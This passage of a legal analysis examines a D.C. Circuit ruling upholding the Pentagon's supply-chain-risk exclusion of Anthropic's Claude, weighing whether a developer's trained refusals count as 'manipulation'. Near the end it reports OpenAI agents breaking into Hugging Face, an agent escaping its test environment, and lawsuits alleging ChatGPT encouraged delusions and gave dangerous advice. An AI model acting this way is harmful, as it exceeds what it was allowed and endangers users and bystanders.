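3. "Manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, so it covers training of this kind.
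4. The Department will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic could train new limits into any of them.
5. The Department could therefore reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work it considered authorised and necessary.

The evidence for the second step came from Anthropic's own descriptions. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a constitution, a document of principles that Jared Kaplan said includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". On this evidence, Katsas called manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's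 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the third step. Lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it, so a ban on stealing, embezzling or "otherwise taking" goods would not normally cover buying them. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson limited it to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

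Both readings have support in the text. When Congress passed the 2018 statute, it had the 2011 one as a model, but it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also added "extract data", which need not be malicious either. These changes favour Katsas's reading. But if any deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malicious functions, because both are already kinds of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant.

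The fourth and fifth steps have a different weakness. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse some requests, but the dispute was over other limits, which it had not trained into Claude Gov. To connect the two, the majority had to predict that Anthropic might one day use training to enforce its contract. It based this prediction on past refusals, such as those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on the disagreement over an overseas operation.

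The standard of review explains much of the difference. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved. Under that standard, the government's fear of an event can be reasonable even if the event is unlikely.

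### Why both rulings can stand, and where they clash

The appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that statute defines a risk more narrowly. A company can therefore meet the other statute's definition without meeting section 3252's.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution because they give opposite reasons for the government's actions. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech but held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It reasoned in part that the Department had kept pursuing the relationship after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, according to The National Law Review. Lin cited later negotiations as evidence that the Department did not fear sabotage.

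These two inferences are compatible. A department that keeps negotiating with a supplier may not mind its criticism much and probably does not expect it to commit sabotage. Together they suggest the Department mainly wanted Claude on its own terms and used the designation as pressure. That would be a more ordinary motive than spite or fear, but Congress did not give agencies the power to exclude suppliers to help them bargain. Bargaining isn't the whole explanation, because Lin also had before her Trump's and Hegseth's public statements and a much wider set of measures, including the contractor boycott.

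The courts also disagreed about whether skipping a hearing was harmless. The Department emailed its notice on 4 March, after Hegseth had decided, and sent its supporting materials on 19 March. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June, three months after the exclusion. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. Lin held that the government's procedural errors under the other statute were not harmless. Her view is more realistic, because a secretary who has publicly called a supplier a security risk will find it embarrassing to change his mind.

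Anthropic had also argued that ending its contracts would have solved the problem with less damage to its reputation. The majority replied that a termination for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising, and noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The valuation is good evidence that the label did not ruin Anthropic, but a smaller supplier with most of its sales in defence might not survive the same treatment.

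### Three ordinary products

A broad definition may be harmless if other parts of the statute stop an agency from misusing it. Three common products show how much depends on those protections.

The National Law Review warns that software designed to stop working when the customer does not pay fits the majority's definition, because the seller has designed it to deny the customer its use. Wanting to be paid is not a bad motive, but under the majority's reasoning motive does not matter. The seller's protection is that the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, and paying the bill is clearly milder. On Henderson's reading, the case would not reach those findings, because a payment lock described in the contract is not deceptive.

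A supplier that can push updates can change how its product works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer read the ruling as treating Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to push updates as enough. Henderson would require a risk that the supplier would use an update to subvert or deceive. The obvious milder measure is to test each update before installing it, as the Department already did with Claude. The majority answered that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The same is true of nearly all modern software, so if courts always accept this answer, the duty to consider milder measures will protect few suppliers.

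Rival models with the same refusals are the hardest products for the majority to explain. OpenAI and Google train their models not to help with biological weapons, so by the majority's reasoning they manipulate those models too. OpenAI's filters also give it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The majority's explanation for treating Anthropic differently is that the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

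That explains the Department's choice, but the statute's definition of risk does not refer to contract terms. In effect, almost every AI supplier meets the definition, and the Secretary decides which ones to exclude. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The remaining check is the court's review of the Secretary's written findings, which will be quite deferential.

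### What other contractors have to do

The ruling lets the Department keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. As the Associated Press pointed out, it does not exclude them from the rest of the federal government. A firm can therefore use Claude in its work for a civilian agency but not in its work for the Air Force.

A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids contractors to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". If a shipbuilder uses Claude to write navigation software for the Navy, the clause clearly covers that software. It is uncertain whether the clause also covers a payroll tool with Claude inside that the shipbuilder uses to pay the programmers. The National Law Review expects some contractors to avoid the question by removing Anthropic's products entirely. If many do, they will partly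 recreate the general boycott that Lin held unlawful.

Lawyers disagree about what is in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion order as an active requirement. Steptoe points out that the Department had not posted a formal order on the System for Award Management, the government's supplier database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Steptoe also thinks the Department may be exceeding its authority by telling some contractors to keep Anthropic's products off certain systems even for work outside government contracts.

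Contractors have received differently worded requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. A contractor that answers carelessly may certify falsely, because a tool it bought from another firm can contain an Anthropic model, and a false certification can lead to a fraud claim. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, called the decision "troubling" and complained of uncertainty for contractors.

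### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which requires the votes of a majority of its active judges. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the decision puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and secretary of defense, supported the request, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

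*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute filed against a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. The government filed its opposition on 18 November.

Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the count probably leaves out many requests that the court turned down without attracting attention. But Henderson's dissent and the number of firms that the definition could cover make this case a stronger candidate for rehearing than most. A rehearing would not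 by itself lift the exclusion, because the court declined in April to suspend it.

### Reliable tools or fewer safeguards

A military must be able to refuse equipment that may fail when a commander needs it. It must also be able to keep that equipment out of products it buys from others, which contracts with one supplier cannot do. If Congress had not given the Department this power, a component that officials had good reason to distrust could stay in hundreds of systems while they renegotiated each contract. Judges are also badly placed to decide during a war which software is dependable. These are good reasons for an exclusion power and for some deference to the officials who use it.

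They are weaker reasons for applying it to a supplier that has disclosed its limits. The Department knew what Anthropic's contract prohibited because Anthropic had written it down and defended it for months. A supplier that quietly trained a model to avoid the same tasks would have caused a worse surprise but given officials less to cite. Katsas built much of his argument on what Anthropic "admits" about its training. A cautious general counsel who reads the opinion may advise a developer to publish less about what its models refuse and why. Government buyers and outside testers would then have to discover by experiment what they could have read in a published behaviour document.

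The ruling also means that a developer that insists on a limit risks having every defence contractor remove its product, rather than just losing a sale. The size of the effect on developers is hard to predict. OpenAI kept filters and some restrictions in its February agreement, so the government did not demand the removal of every safeguard. Anthropic has kept its two limits and continued to grow. The pressure is probably greatest on smaller firms and on integrators, which have no reason to defend another company's restrictions and may choose a model with fewer.

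States are pressing developers in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Eight state attorneys general had sued the company a month earlier, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

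The two kinds of legal action conflict less than they appear to. The states are mainly concerned with a product's effects on the public and bystanders, while the Department wants a version for trained officials that refuses fewer requests. A developer can often satisfy both by selling separate models, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But some safeguards belong in every version, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment is as dangerous on a military network as on a commercial one. A rule that treats any built-in restriction as a possible supply-chain risk covers these safeguards as well as limits on targeting.

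A supplier that drops a safeguard at the government's request may have a defence if somebody sues over the result. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some state-law claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A contract that says only "any lawful use" is not a precise specification. A developer that wants the protection would need the Department to state in writing which safeguard to remove and to acknowledge the developer's warning. That record would also give an inspector general or a congressional committee something definite to review.

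Congress could also narrow the statute without depriving the Department of reliable tools. It could let an agency order the removal of any product whose disclosed limits do not suit its missions, with notice to the supplier but without finding it a security risk. Agencies could reserve the security-risk label for hidden functions, data theft and sabotage. A developer could then tell the government exactly what its model will not do and expect, at worst, to lose the work.
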